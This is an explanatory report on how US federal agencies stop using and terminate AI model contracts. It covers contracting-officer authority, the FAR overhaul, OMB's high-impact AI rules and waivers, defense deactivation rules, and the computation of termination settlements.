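# Ending Government AI Contracts: Wind-Down Clauses, Transition Periods and Continuity Rules

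## What governments buy when they buy AI, and what ending it involves

Government agencies use AI models to summarize documents, draft text, write software and sort intelligence reports. They seldom build large models themselves, and instead buy access from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or from firms that resell the models or build them into larger systems. An agency may later have to stop using a model at short notice because testers find it unsafe, another part of the government bars its supplier, or the supplier withdraws it. The wind-down is the period between deciding to stop using a system and actually stopping. In the United States, federal purchasing rules largely determine who can end the contract, what the government then owes the supplier, how long the old system may keep running and how quickly the agency can buy a replacement.

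### Who can bind the government

A federal contract binds the government only if a contracting officer with the right authority signs it. The agency appoints the officer in writing, with a certificate that states any special limits on the officer's power. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Part 1 of its rewritten text, which the government publishes online as the *FAR Overhaul*, allows only contracting officers to sign, administer or terminate contracts.

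The head of a claims office who loses confidence in a model can tell staff to stop using it, but the contract continues until a contracting officer ends it. The contracting officer's representative, who monitors the supplier's work from day to day, cannot change the price, quantity, delivery or any other term either. An official who lacks the authority to extend a service but asks the supplier for one more month has made an "unauthorized commitment". The supplier cannot count on payment unless a senior contracting official approves the arrangement afterward, which requires, among other things, that the price was fair and that money was available at the time.

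The overhauled text encourages agencies to give authority for very small purchases, called micro-purchases, to the employees who will use the product. An office can therefore buy a few chatbot subscriptions without involving contracting staff, and an agency that wants to end all use of a model may first have to find out who bought it.

### The rulebooks and their numbers

The FAR applies to all executive agencies and fills chapter 1 of Title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. Agencies may add supplements, which may not conflict with the FAR unless a law or an approved exception allows it. Two supplements matter most for AI. The Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) has the Defense FAR Supplement, or DFARS, in chapter 2. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can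 use, has the GSAR in chapter 5.

A supplement's section numbers begin with its chapter number, so DFARS 201.107 adds to FAR 1.107, and GSAR numbers begin with 5. FAR Part 52 contains the standard contract clauses, and the two digits after "52.2" identify the part that governs each clause's use. For example, 52.212-4 falls under Part 12 (commercial purchases) and 52.249-2 under Part 49 (terminations).

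A defense contract can carry clauses from both the FAR and the DFARS, but one for commercial products or services carries fewer. Under the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*, a DFARS clause applies to commercial products and services only if the instructions for using that clause include them. Lawyers who find an exit term in the DFARS have to check those instructions before relying on it.

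These citations are harder to follow than they were in 2024, because the government is rewriting the whole FAR. An executive order of April 2025 directed the FAR Council, the interagency body that issues the regulation, to keep only provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The council began by posting model replacement texts, which agencies adopted through class deviations, or permissions to depart from the FAR in more than one contract action. The Commerce Department (2025) used a single deviation to give its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 through 53, and postponed effective dates from December 15, 2025, to January 15, 2026. The Pentagon issued its deviations part by part, and its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists documents dated from December 2025 to March 2026.

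Formal rulemaking followed. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, described it as the step that writes into the FAR what agencies had begun to do under temporary deviations. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a running guide from the law firm Wiley, lists proposals the council published on June 23 and September 18, 2026, with a last set of four still to be issued. Until final rules take effect, the Code of Federal Regulations still holds the old text, while contracting officers in nearly every agency work from the new one. The codified provision on contracting officers, *1.602-1 Authority*, is effectively the predecessor of the new 1.402-1, and readers may see either number.

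| Subject | Codified FAR | Overhauled text |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer's authority | 1.602-1 | 1.402-1 |
| Grounds for an award without competition | 6.302 | 6.103 |
| Written justification for such an award | 6.303 and 6.304 | 6.104 |
| Supply-chain prohibitions | mainly Part 4 | Part 40 |
| Ordering from GSA Schedules | Subpart 8.4 | GSAR |
| Termination clauses, non-commercial contracts | 52.249 series | 52.249 series |

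The clause numbers may also change. In FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (2026), the termination clauses keep their 52.249 numbers, but the council raises the possibility of moving every clause to a new subpart, where all numbers would begin with 52.4, to keep old and new versions apart. The proposals also make substantive changes that, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), go well beyond the deviations, including much shorter deadlines for a supplier's paperwork after a termination.

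The terms for leaving a contract depend more on the contract's date than on the latest text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). FAR changes normally apply to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. A contracting officer may add a new clause to an existing contract, but has to give the supplier something in return. A model bought in 2024 is therefore likely to have 2024 exit terms. Clauses without a basis in statute also face periodic review. Under the June 2026 proposal, such a clause would normally stay in force in an existing contract until the parties modify the contract.

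### Four routes by which a model reaches an agency

An agency can subscribe to a commercial AI service directly, order one through a GSA Schedule, buy a larger product that contains an AI model, or negotiate an other transaction agreement. The exit terms differ a good deal among these routes.

| Route | Who owes the agency performance | Exit terms that come by default | Exit terms to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
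| Commercial subscription | Supplier or reseller | Termination for convenience; termination for cause | Extra months of access, return of data, help for a successor |
| GSA Schedule order | Holder of the Schedule contract | The same two, through the Schedule contract | The same items, in the order itself |
| Model inside an integrator's product | Integrator | Those in the integrator's contract; none against the model's maker | Power to switch off or replace the model alone |
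| Other transaction agreement | Supplier | None from the FAR | All of them, including the right to terminate |

Clause 52.212-4 provides the two default ways for the government to end a commercial contract. Termination for convenience lets the government leave without any fault by the supplier, but it must pay a settlement. Termination for cause applies when the supplier has failed to perform. The parties can change both provisions. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) counted 21 terms in the clause and found that contracting officers could tailor 14 of them, including the termination paragraphs.

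Apart from those two exits, an agency's options when it ends a contract depend mostly on the supplier's license. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* has agencies acquire commercial software under the licenses that suppliers customarily offer the public, to the extent that those licenses fit federal law and the agency's needs. The government should have only the rights that the license specifies, and it generally may not require technical information that the supplier does not customarily give other customers. These limits make sense for buying quickly, but they provide little help when an agency leaves. They do not oblige a supplier to document the agency's custom setup for a competitor or to keep an old model version online.

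A Schedule order has the same basis, but agencies place it under a long-term contract that GSA negotiates with a supplier for use across the government. Part 12 directs buyers to such existing contracts first when they offer a commercial product that meets the need. Ending one agency's order leaves the Schedule contract in place for other agencies. GSA proposed on September 22, 2026, to move the ordering rules from the FAR to the GSAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

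An agency may buy AI through an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into a larger system, as the data-analysis firm Palantir did with Anthropic's model, Claude. The agency may then have no contract with the model's maker. The termination clauses in its contract with the integrator let the government end all or part of that contract, but it is hard to remove only the model if it has no separate price or line there. How fast the maker could withdraw the model depends on a private agreement between the maker and the integrator, which the agency may never have seen.

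Most FAR clauses do not apply to other transaction agreements unless the parties write them in. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could deal with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the military often uses them for prototypes. An agency can leave without alleging fault only if the agreement allows it, and terms for payment after termination and help during a handover also have to be written in. The agency's negotiators can draft exit terms that suit an AI model better than the standard clauses do, but they can also forget to include any.

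The Pentagon used this last type for its best-known AI purchases. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that each would receive $200 million, after a similar award to OpenAI the month before. News reports commonly called the awards contracts, but Anthropic described its own more precisely as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The other three companies received theirs under the same kind of authority. The government may spend up to the ceiling but does not promise to reach it.

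A government can also get the same company's model through several routes at once. xAI said on the day of its Pentagon award that it had joined the GSA Schedule (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon, offered its model through Palantir's product on classified networks, and had a separate arrangement to serve more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Dropping one company's model may therefore require several contract actions, by different officials and on different terms.

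### Four acts of stopping

When an agency announces that it has "stopped using" a model, it may mean that it no longer uses the model, no longer pays for it, has removed the software, or has ended the function that the model served. An agency can do any one of these without the other three.

A benefits agency might use a model to summarize claims for its examiners. If the summaries start to contain invented diagnoses, the agency can block access that afternoon, and examiners go back to reading whole files. This stops only the use of the model, since the prepaid subscription runs until September and the link between the model and the claims database stays installed. If the model works well but the budget is short, the agency can decline to renew in June and make no further payments, while examiners use the months it has already bought. If the database link is a security risk, technicians can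 delete it, and examiners can keep using the same model in a web browser under the same subscription. The agency may also decide that short claims need no summary. That ends the function, but the software stays in place and the agency still pays for it to draft letters.

Different people control these acts. An office head can usually stop use, but the contracting officer controls payment under a contract. Technical staff, and often an integrator, handle removal. An agency may have no power to end a function that a statute requires it to perform.

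The acts also take very different amounts of time. When the Pentagon gave itself six months in 2026 to remove Claude from classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quoted a source close to Palantir who called swapping one model for another simple. The rest of the work was slower, because staff had to undo each integration separately and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that the people doing the work would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while a new model made different ones. The estimate of an easy swap is weak evidence about how long a full removal takes, because it covers only the model and comes from someone close to a company with an interest in the outcome.

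No standard FAR clause is called a wind-down clause. The rules that govern an exit are spread across stop-work orders, the termination clauses, the continuity-of-services clause, the option to extend services, the supply-chain prohibitions in Part 40, the exceptions to competition in Part 6 and, outside the FAR, the government's continuity directives and its policies on AI use. An agency can write its own wind-down clause, since the FAR's guiding principles permit any practice that serves the government's interest unless a law, order or regulation addresses or forbids it. If the contract has no such clause, officials must plan the exit using rules written for other purposes. Some of those rules let the government end a contract almost at will, while others are meant to prevent any gap in service. Together, do they make it easier to keep an AI system running than to stop it?

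## Stopping use at once when a system is unsafe

Officials other than office heads can also halt the use of an AI system while its contract continues. The official who gave the underlying computer system its security approval can withdraw it. Every agency must also have a chief AI officer, who oversees whether riskier uses meet federal requirements.

For civilian agencies, the grounds for stopping come mainly from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It places the duty to stop on the agency rather than on any single official. The agency must let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level assess and accept the risk of each use, so the official who accepted the risk is the obvious person to order a halt. The memorandum gives members of the public no rights, so an applicant harmed by the use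 of a model cannot use it to force a shutdown.

### Which uses the rules cover

The duty to stop applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain critical assets. AI can be high-impact even if a person approves the final decision. If an examiner nearly always accepts a model's recommendations to deny claims, the model is probably a principal basis for those denials, whereas a model that only corrects the grammar of the examiner's letters is not.

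OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes such AI is high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must write down the reasons and notify the chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time.

High-impact uses must meet seven minimum practices. Before deployment, the agency tests the system and completes an impact assessment. A reviewer from outside the development team examines the assessment, and an accountable official signs it. During use, the agency monitors performance, trains the operators and makes sure people can intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. Users and the public must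 also be able to give feedback.

If a high-impact use does not meet these practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." This requirement covers only the AI functionality, so a benefits office can switch off the model that scores applications and keep the case-management software around it. OMB does not explain what "safely" requires. It separately tells agencies to have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs poorly until they have fixed it, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. It sets no error rate at which an agency must act.

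### Waivers and other ways to continue

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place. M-25-21 has no procedure for extending that deadline, but it allows waivers. A chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a specific system after finding that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The finding must be in writing and based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

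Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and had to publish waiver summaries by the April deadline. Agencies may add stricter conditions. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," according to the National Law Review.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible.

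### What agencies disclosed after the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies in April 2026 and found uneven compliance. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to questions.

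Other agencies reclassified uses as not high-impact, which removes the duty to stop them. The Energy Department did this for two deployed uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. In the only active waiver that FedScoop described, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

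The government-wide figures also suggest that classification matters more than waivers. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and 12% of them, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB's list presumes that they are. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the inventory, found that many agencies justified this by stating that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Some of the 110 decisions may well be right, but the public entries make it hard to tell which.

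A dispute at the Small Business Administration shows how much can depend on whether a system is labeled high-impact. The agency was piloting a Palantir system to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its inspector general believed this was a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had left the pilot out of its inventory. It later accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations.

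The government's personnel office has also read the category narrowly. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside it (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026), although OMB's list includes hiring and pre-employment screening. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency still had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

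### Weapons and other defense systems

M-25-21 covers much of the Defense Department's office software but not AI that forms part of a national security system. A framework issued under President Biden set minimum risk practices for those systems. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) replaced the underlying Biden memorandum on June 5, 2026, and provided no comparable framework.

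NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency leaders accountable for how their organizations use AI. It is also meant to prevent companies from disabling a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The chain of command therefore decides whether to switch such a system off.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets more detailed rules for weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must have clear procedures for trained operators to turn functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must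 stop the attack or get further input from an operator. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

These requirements cover what operators must be able to do, but the directive does not set a failure rate or number of near misses after which a commander must switch a weapon off. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that the deactivation procedures are clear. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover the underlying design requirement.

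The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a language model that sorts intelligence reports, even if an officer later uses the reports to choose a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring some of these models under the directive's deactivation rules.

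NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. By early December, there was no public report that the department had issued it, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

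### A benefits model that denies the wrong people

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to read 900 benefit applications a day. The model recommends approval or denial, and examiners almost always follow it. An appeals officer then notices that five applicants were denied for missing pay slips that are in their files. Appeals are a slow way to find such an error because each applicant must first receive a letter and object to it. Regular checks of a sample of denials could have caught it earlier.

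The appeals officer tells the program manager, whose staff check 50 recent denials and find that 12 are wrong. The manager signed the risk acceptance for the model and can order a halt within hours. M-25-21 prescribes no form for the order and does not require the chief AI officer's consent. The manager would still be wise to tell that officer, who may have to revisit a waiver or report a change.

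That afternoon, technicians disable the recommendation function and leave the case software running. They save the logs and record which version of the model was in use, since the supplier may change it overnight. Mailroom staff hold the unsent denial letters. Analysts look for the date when the errors began and list every denial since then, so that examiners can reopen those cases before the applicants' appeal deadlines. New applications go to examiners, who read them from the beginning.

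The manager also calls the contracting officer, because the contract is still in force. If the agency prepaid for a year, the supplier keeps the money for now. If the agency pays per document, its bills fall to whatever minimum the contract sets. The agency owes no termination settlement, because it has not terminated the contract. Supplier staff working on the system may keep working and billing until the contracting officer issues a stop-work order. The manager should not offer the supplier extra money for an urgent repair, because that would be an unauthorized commitment.

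Without the model, the agency's 20 examiners can each decide about 15 applications a day, or about 300 in total. With 900 new applications arriving daily, the backlog grows by about 3,000 every working week, even before anyone reopens old denials. A full stop spares some applicants a wrongful denial but makes many others wait, including people who would have received a correct approval the same day.

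A partial stop may be better. If the model recommends denial in 270 of the 900 cases, the examiners can decide those themselves and accept the model's approvals. This works only if the approvals are reliable, which the sample of 50 denials did not test. Deciding the 270 cases also leaves the examiners almost no time to reopen old ones.

### What an official must write to continue or to stop

On paper, the burden of proof falls on those who want to keep the system running. The manager in the example can switch the model off with an email. Keeping a non-compliant high-impact use running requires a written finding by a senior official, a report to OMB and a public summary, although the other ways of continuing require less.

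| Choice | What M-25-21 requires in writing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the AI off | No set form | Any official with authority over the use |
| Keep a compliant system that makes errors | Updated monitoring and mitigation records; no new approval | Usually the official who accepted the risk |
| Keep a non-compliant high-impact use | Risk-based finding, report to OMB, public summary, yearly certification | Chief AI officer personally |
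| Rule that a listed use is not high-impact | Written reasons, public summary | An appropriate agency official, subject to the chief AI officer's review |
| Run it as a limited pilot | Certification | Chief AI officer |

If a system meets all seven practices but still gets decisions wrong, no one has to justify leaving it on as long as the agency is monitoring it and working on the errors. OMB requires the agency to stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risk, but officials can spend a long time trying before they decide they can't. Agencies therefore face a much heavier burden to justify continued use when paperwork is missing than when results are bad, although bad results are the more likely reason for an emergency stop.

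The waiver test also makes it easier for agencies that have become dependent on a non-compliant system to keep using it. An agency that has let its trained examiners go could easily show that losing its model would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, while an agency that still has enough examiners would struggle to show this.

Staffing cuts can make it hard to stop using an unsafe AI system at once, because an office without enough people to check a model's work is unlikely to have enough to take that work over. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks, because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and report back,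 with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Rojas was one official at a conference, and a Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event favored keeping people involved.

On OMB's reporting form, agencies state whether a deployed high-impact use has an appropriate fail-safe and an appeal process, but not who would do the work with the AI off or how many cases they could handle. A fail-safe that blocks a suspect denial protects the applicant from that error, but someone still has to decide the claim. Contract terms can strengthen an agency's power to stop using a system. The General Services Administration's draft AI clause included a right to suspend use, and *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that the revised clause would become mandatory on October 19, 2026. But even with that right, a manager who has no examiners may leave a faulty model running because the alternative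 is to decide no claims at all.

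## Ending the contract

Once an office has switched a model off, the contracting officer can let the contract expire, order a temporary stop, terminate for convenience, or terminate because the supplier has failed. The table lists these choices from mildest to most severe.

| Choice | When it is available | Notice | Supplier's duty | What the supplier receives | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
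| Let an option lapse | At the end of a contract period | None | Finish the current period | The price of that period | Nothing to settle |
| Stop-work order | Any time, if the contract has the clause | Written order naming the clause | Stop the work covered and limit costs | An adjustment for delay and added cost | Claim normally due within 30 days after the stoppage |
| Convenience, commercial | Any time | Notice, with no waiting period | Stop at once and make subcontractors stop | A share of the price, plus reasonable charges | No fixed deadline |
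| Convenience, non-commercial | Any time it serves the government's interest | Written notice giving extent and effective date | Stop as directed, end subcontracts, hand over unfinished work | Costs, profit on them and settlement expenses | One year to file a proposal |
| Cause, commercial | The supplier breaches or cannot give adequate assurances | Cure notice unless delivery is late, then a final decision | Fix the failure or stop | Payment for accepted items only | Until any appeal ends |
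| Default, non-commercial | Late delivery, poor progress or another breach | Usually a 10-day cure notice, except for late delivery | Fix the failure or stop; hand over materials if told to | Payment for accepted items and materials taken | Until any appeal ends |

### Letting an option lapse

Many federal contracts run for a base year, followed by option years at prices the parties set in advance. Only the government can exercise an option. To renew under the usual clause, 52.217-9, the contracting officer must notify the supplier in time. If the officer does nothing, the contract ends. The overhauled commercial terms, which the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) reproduces, include a notice to bidders that the government may decline options even though it counted their prices when choosing a winner.

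An agency that lets a contract lapse pays nothing beyond the current period and does not have to give a reason, but it has to wait until the option date. If a model that costs $1 million a month fails in the fourth month of a contract year, waiting costs the agency another $8 million.

### Stop-work orders

A stop-work order gives the agency time to investigate before it decides whether to terminate. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* lets the contracting officer halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the supplier agrees. Before the period ends, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. If the officer does neither, the order expires and the supplier must resume work.

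The Air Force missed that deadline in *Wolverine Tube*, which the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals decided in January 2026. The Air Force had told a maker of air cargo pallets to stop work after a competitor protested the award, and it took no further action when the protest ended. After 90 days the company resumed work and bought tooling and materials. More than a year later, the Air Force terminated the contract for convenience and argued that the stop-work order had been in force all along. Inside Government Contracts' *Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that the board rejected this argument because the order cited the clause with the 90-day limit. The company still has to prove that most of its costs were reasonable.

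Many AI purchases have no stop-work clause. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *42.1305 Contract clauses* allows contracting officers to include one in negotiated contracts but doesn't require it. The overhauled list of clauses for commercial contracts includes a stop order only for bid protests. Officers generally need a deviation to add an unlisted clause, unless their agency's supplement calls for it. An agency that buys a model on standard commercial terms can stop using it during an investigation, but probably has to keep paying unless the supplier agrees to a pause.

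### Terminating a commercial contract for convenience

Paragraph (l) of clause 52.212-4 lets the government end all or any part of a commercial contract "for its sole convenience." The supplier must immediately stop work and make its own suppliers and subcontractors stop. It receives a percentage of the contract price that matches the percentage of work it performed before the notice, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. It must demonstrate those charges from its ordinary records but does not have to follow the government's cost accounting rules.

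Suppose an agency signs a $12 million contract for one year of access to a model and ends it after four months. The supplier has performed a third of the work, so it earns $4 million. It also shows that it paid $400,000 to cancel servers reserved for the agency and $50,000 to close accounts and prepare its claim. The agency owes $4.45 million in total, or $450,000 if it has already paid four monthly invoices.

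The supplier does not receive the $8 million it expected for the other eight months, or the profit in it. It also cannot charge for costs it could reasonably have avoided, such as the $400,000 cancellation fee if another customer would have taken the reserved servers. But the charges can cover more than closing costs. In *SWR, Inc.* (2014), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that they may include spending on the contract that the percentage of completed work does not reflect, if this is needed to compensate the supplier fairly. A company that spent heavily on security approvals in the first month could cite that decision to ask for more than a third of the price.

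### How a prepaid license changes the result

If the agency paid all $12 million at the start, it has to get money back, and the amount depends on how the contract defines work.

| What the agency bought | Share performed after four months | Supplier earns | Agency can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of service | One third | $4 million | $8 million |
| Usage credits, 70% of them spent | 70% | $8.4 million | $3.6 million |
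| A one-year license, delivered and accepted on the first day | 100% | $12 million | Nothing |

The supplier would subtract its $450,000 in charges from either refund. In the last case, termination saves no money, although the agency may still want to end the contract for other reasons.

Clause 52.212-4 can make a refund harder to obtain because its order of precedence ranks addenda, such as an attached license, above the termination paragraph. A license term that makes all fees nonrefundable might therefore override the percentage formula, at least where the term is consistent with federal law. Contracting officers should look for such a term before they send the termination notice, because they have little to bargain with afterward.

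To recover the money, the officer can demand payment after finding that the supplier owes a debt. Simple interest runs from the due date unless the supplier pays within 30 days. If the two sides cannot agree on the debt within 30 days, the officer issues a final decision, which the supplier can appeal. The clause separately requires suppliers to return overpayments they become aware of, but a supplier could argue that a correct advance payment was not an overpayment.

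### Computing a non-commercial settlement

An agency that pays a company to build a custom model may use a non-commercial contract. If the price is fixed, clause 52.249-2 normally governs termination for convenience. The overhaul has not yet changed that clause. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 49*, told GSA's contracting staff that the rewritten Part 49 kept every existing clause word for word.

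The settlement starts from costs instead of a percentage of the price. Suppose the agency ends a $12 million development contract after accepting one finished component. If the parties cannot agree on a sum, the contracting officer adds up the items in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's formula:

| Item | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Contract price of the accepted component | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the unfinished work | $3,200,000 |
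| Cost of settling subcontracts | $500,000 |
| Profit, at 8% of the cost of the unfinished work | $256,000 |
| Accounting, legal and similar settlement expenses | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,106,000** |

The agency subtracts what it has already paid. Apart from settlement expenses, the total cannot exceed the contract price.

A supplier that was losing money on the contract receives less, so that termination doesn't spare it the loss from its own bad bid. If the project would have cost $15 million to complete, the $12 million price covers only 80% of the cost. The officer allows no profit and pays 80% of the $3.7 million in unfinished-work and subcontract costs, which is $2.96 million. With the component and the settlement expenses included, the total falls to $4.11 million.

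### How long settlement takes

Non-commercial suppliers have had one year from termination to submit a settlement proposal. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would cut this to 90 days, and suppliers who need longer would have to request an extension within 60 days. A supplier that misses the deadline would have to accept the amount the contracting officer sets, with no right to appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). Audits of large proposals, which have been required, would instead depend on a risk assessment.

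A shorter filing deadline may not speed up payment. *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, says suppliers would still have to submit the same information, including settled subcontractor costs. It predicts that some will file estimates or incomplete figures, which could lead to more disputes. The forecast comes from lawyers who represent contractors, but it is plausible for a project with several layers of subcontractors.

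The deadlines do not apply directly to commercial contracts, but suppliers have typically treated one year as their deadline for these too, because the old Part 12 pointed officers to Part 49 for guidance. Schwabe's *Part 49* (2025), a comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the rewritten Part 49 still allows its use as guidance for commercial contracts. But the rewritten Part 12, which takes precedence for commercial purchases, forbids officers to use Part 49's procedures. Soon after the notice, the two sides should therefore agree on what the supplier must submit and preferably by when.

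### Terminating because the supplier failed

Under paragraph (m) of the commercial clause, the government can terminate for cause if the supplier breaches any term or fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when asked. Unless the problem is late delivery, the officer must first send a cure notice that identifies the failure and gives the supplier a chance to fix it. The overhauled text sets no minimum period for a cure. The termination notice must give the reasons, state the remedies the government will seek or when it will announce them, and explain the right to appeal.

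A model's mistakes are not automatically a breach of contract. If the benefits agency bought access to a model and the contract set no maximum error rate, 12 wrong denials in a sample of 50 may show that the model is unsuitable without showing that the supplier broke a promise. The standard clause does include a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. This warranty helps the agency more if the contract describes the purpose as "recommend decisions on benefit claims" than as "provide a language model." But an attached license may disclaim the warranty.

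Clause 52.249-8 covers default in non-commercial fixed-price contracts. It usually gives the supplier at least 10 days to fix poor progress or breaches other than late delivery. A supplier in default may have to pay the government's extra cost of buying a replacement. Under both clauses, the government pays for what it has accepted but owes nothing for rejected work.

Termination for cause is therefore cheaper in theory, but it is slower to start and more likely to end in court. After the officer's final decision, the supplier has 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Suppliers who appeal usually try to convert the default into a termination for convenience, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins (2022). The Navy terminated its A-12 attack aircraft contract for default in 1991, and the parties did not settle the resulting litigation until 2014.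 If an agency needs to drop an unsafe model within a week, paying a convenience settlement will often be the better choice.

### Limits on the power to terminate

The government can terminate a contract for convenience on broad grounds. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives restructured contracts and work brought in-house as examples of terminations in the government's interest. The power is also well established. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a convenience clause into a military housing contract that had omitted it, because regulations required one. An agency could not expect a court to do the same for an other transaction agreement, because the regulations do not require the clause in those agreements.

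Courts ask whether officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised its pest-control work to one company, knowing that it could get the work done more cheaply elsewhere, and then did so. The Court of Claims would not let the Navy use the convenience clause to avoid paying damages. Some suppliers read the decision to mean that the government can use the clause only if circumstances change after the award. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected that broad reading in *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996). In that case, the Army had ended a demolition contract to hold a new competition after the estimate for asbestos removal rose. The court treated *Torncello* as a case about a government that never intended to keep its promise.

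Suppliers rarely win claims of bad faith. *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002) requires clear and convincing evidence, typically of a specific intent to injure the supplier. But a supplier that proves bad faith can claim breach damages, including lost profit. At a 25% margin on the remaining $8 million of the commercial contract, lost profit would add $2 million to the award.

*Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987) called default termination a drastic sanction and required the government to prove that it was justified. If the government can't prove this, the clauses convert the termination into one for convenience, and the supplier receives the ordinary settlement but normally no lost profit. When an officer wrongly alleges default, the government usually pays that settlement with interest and spends years on legal work.

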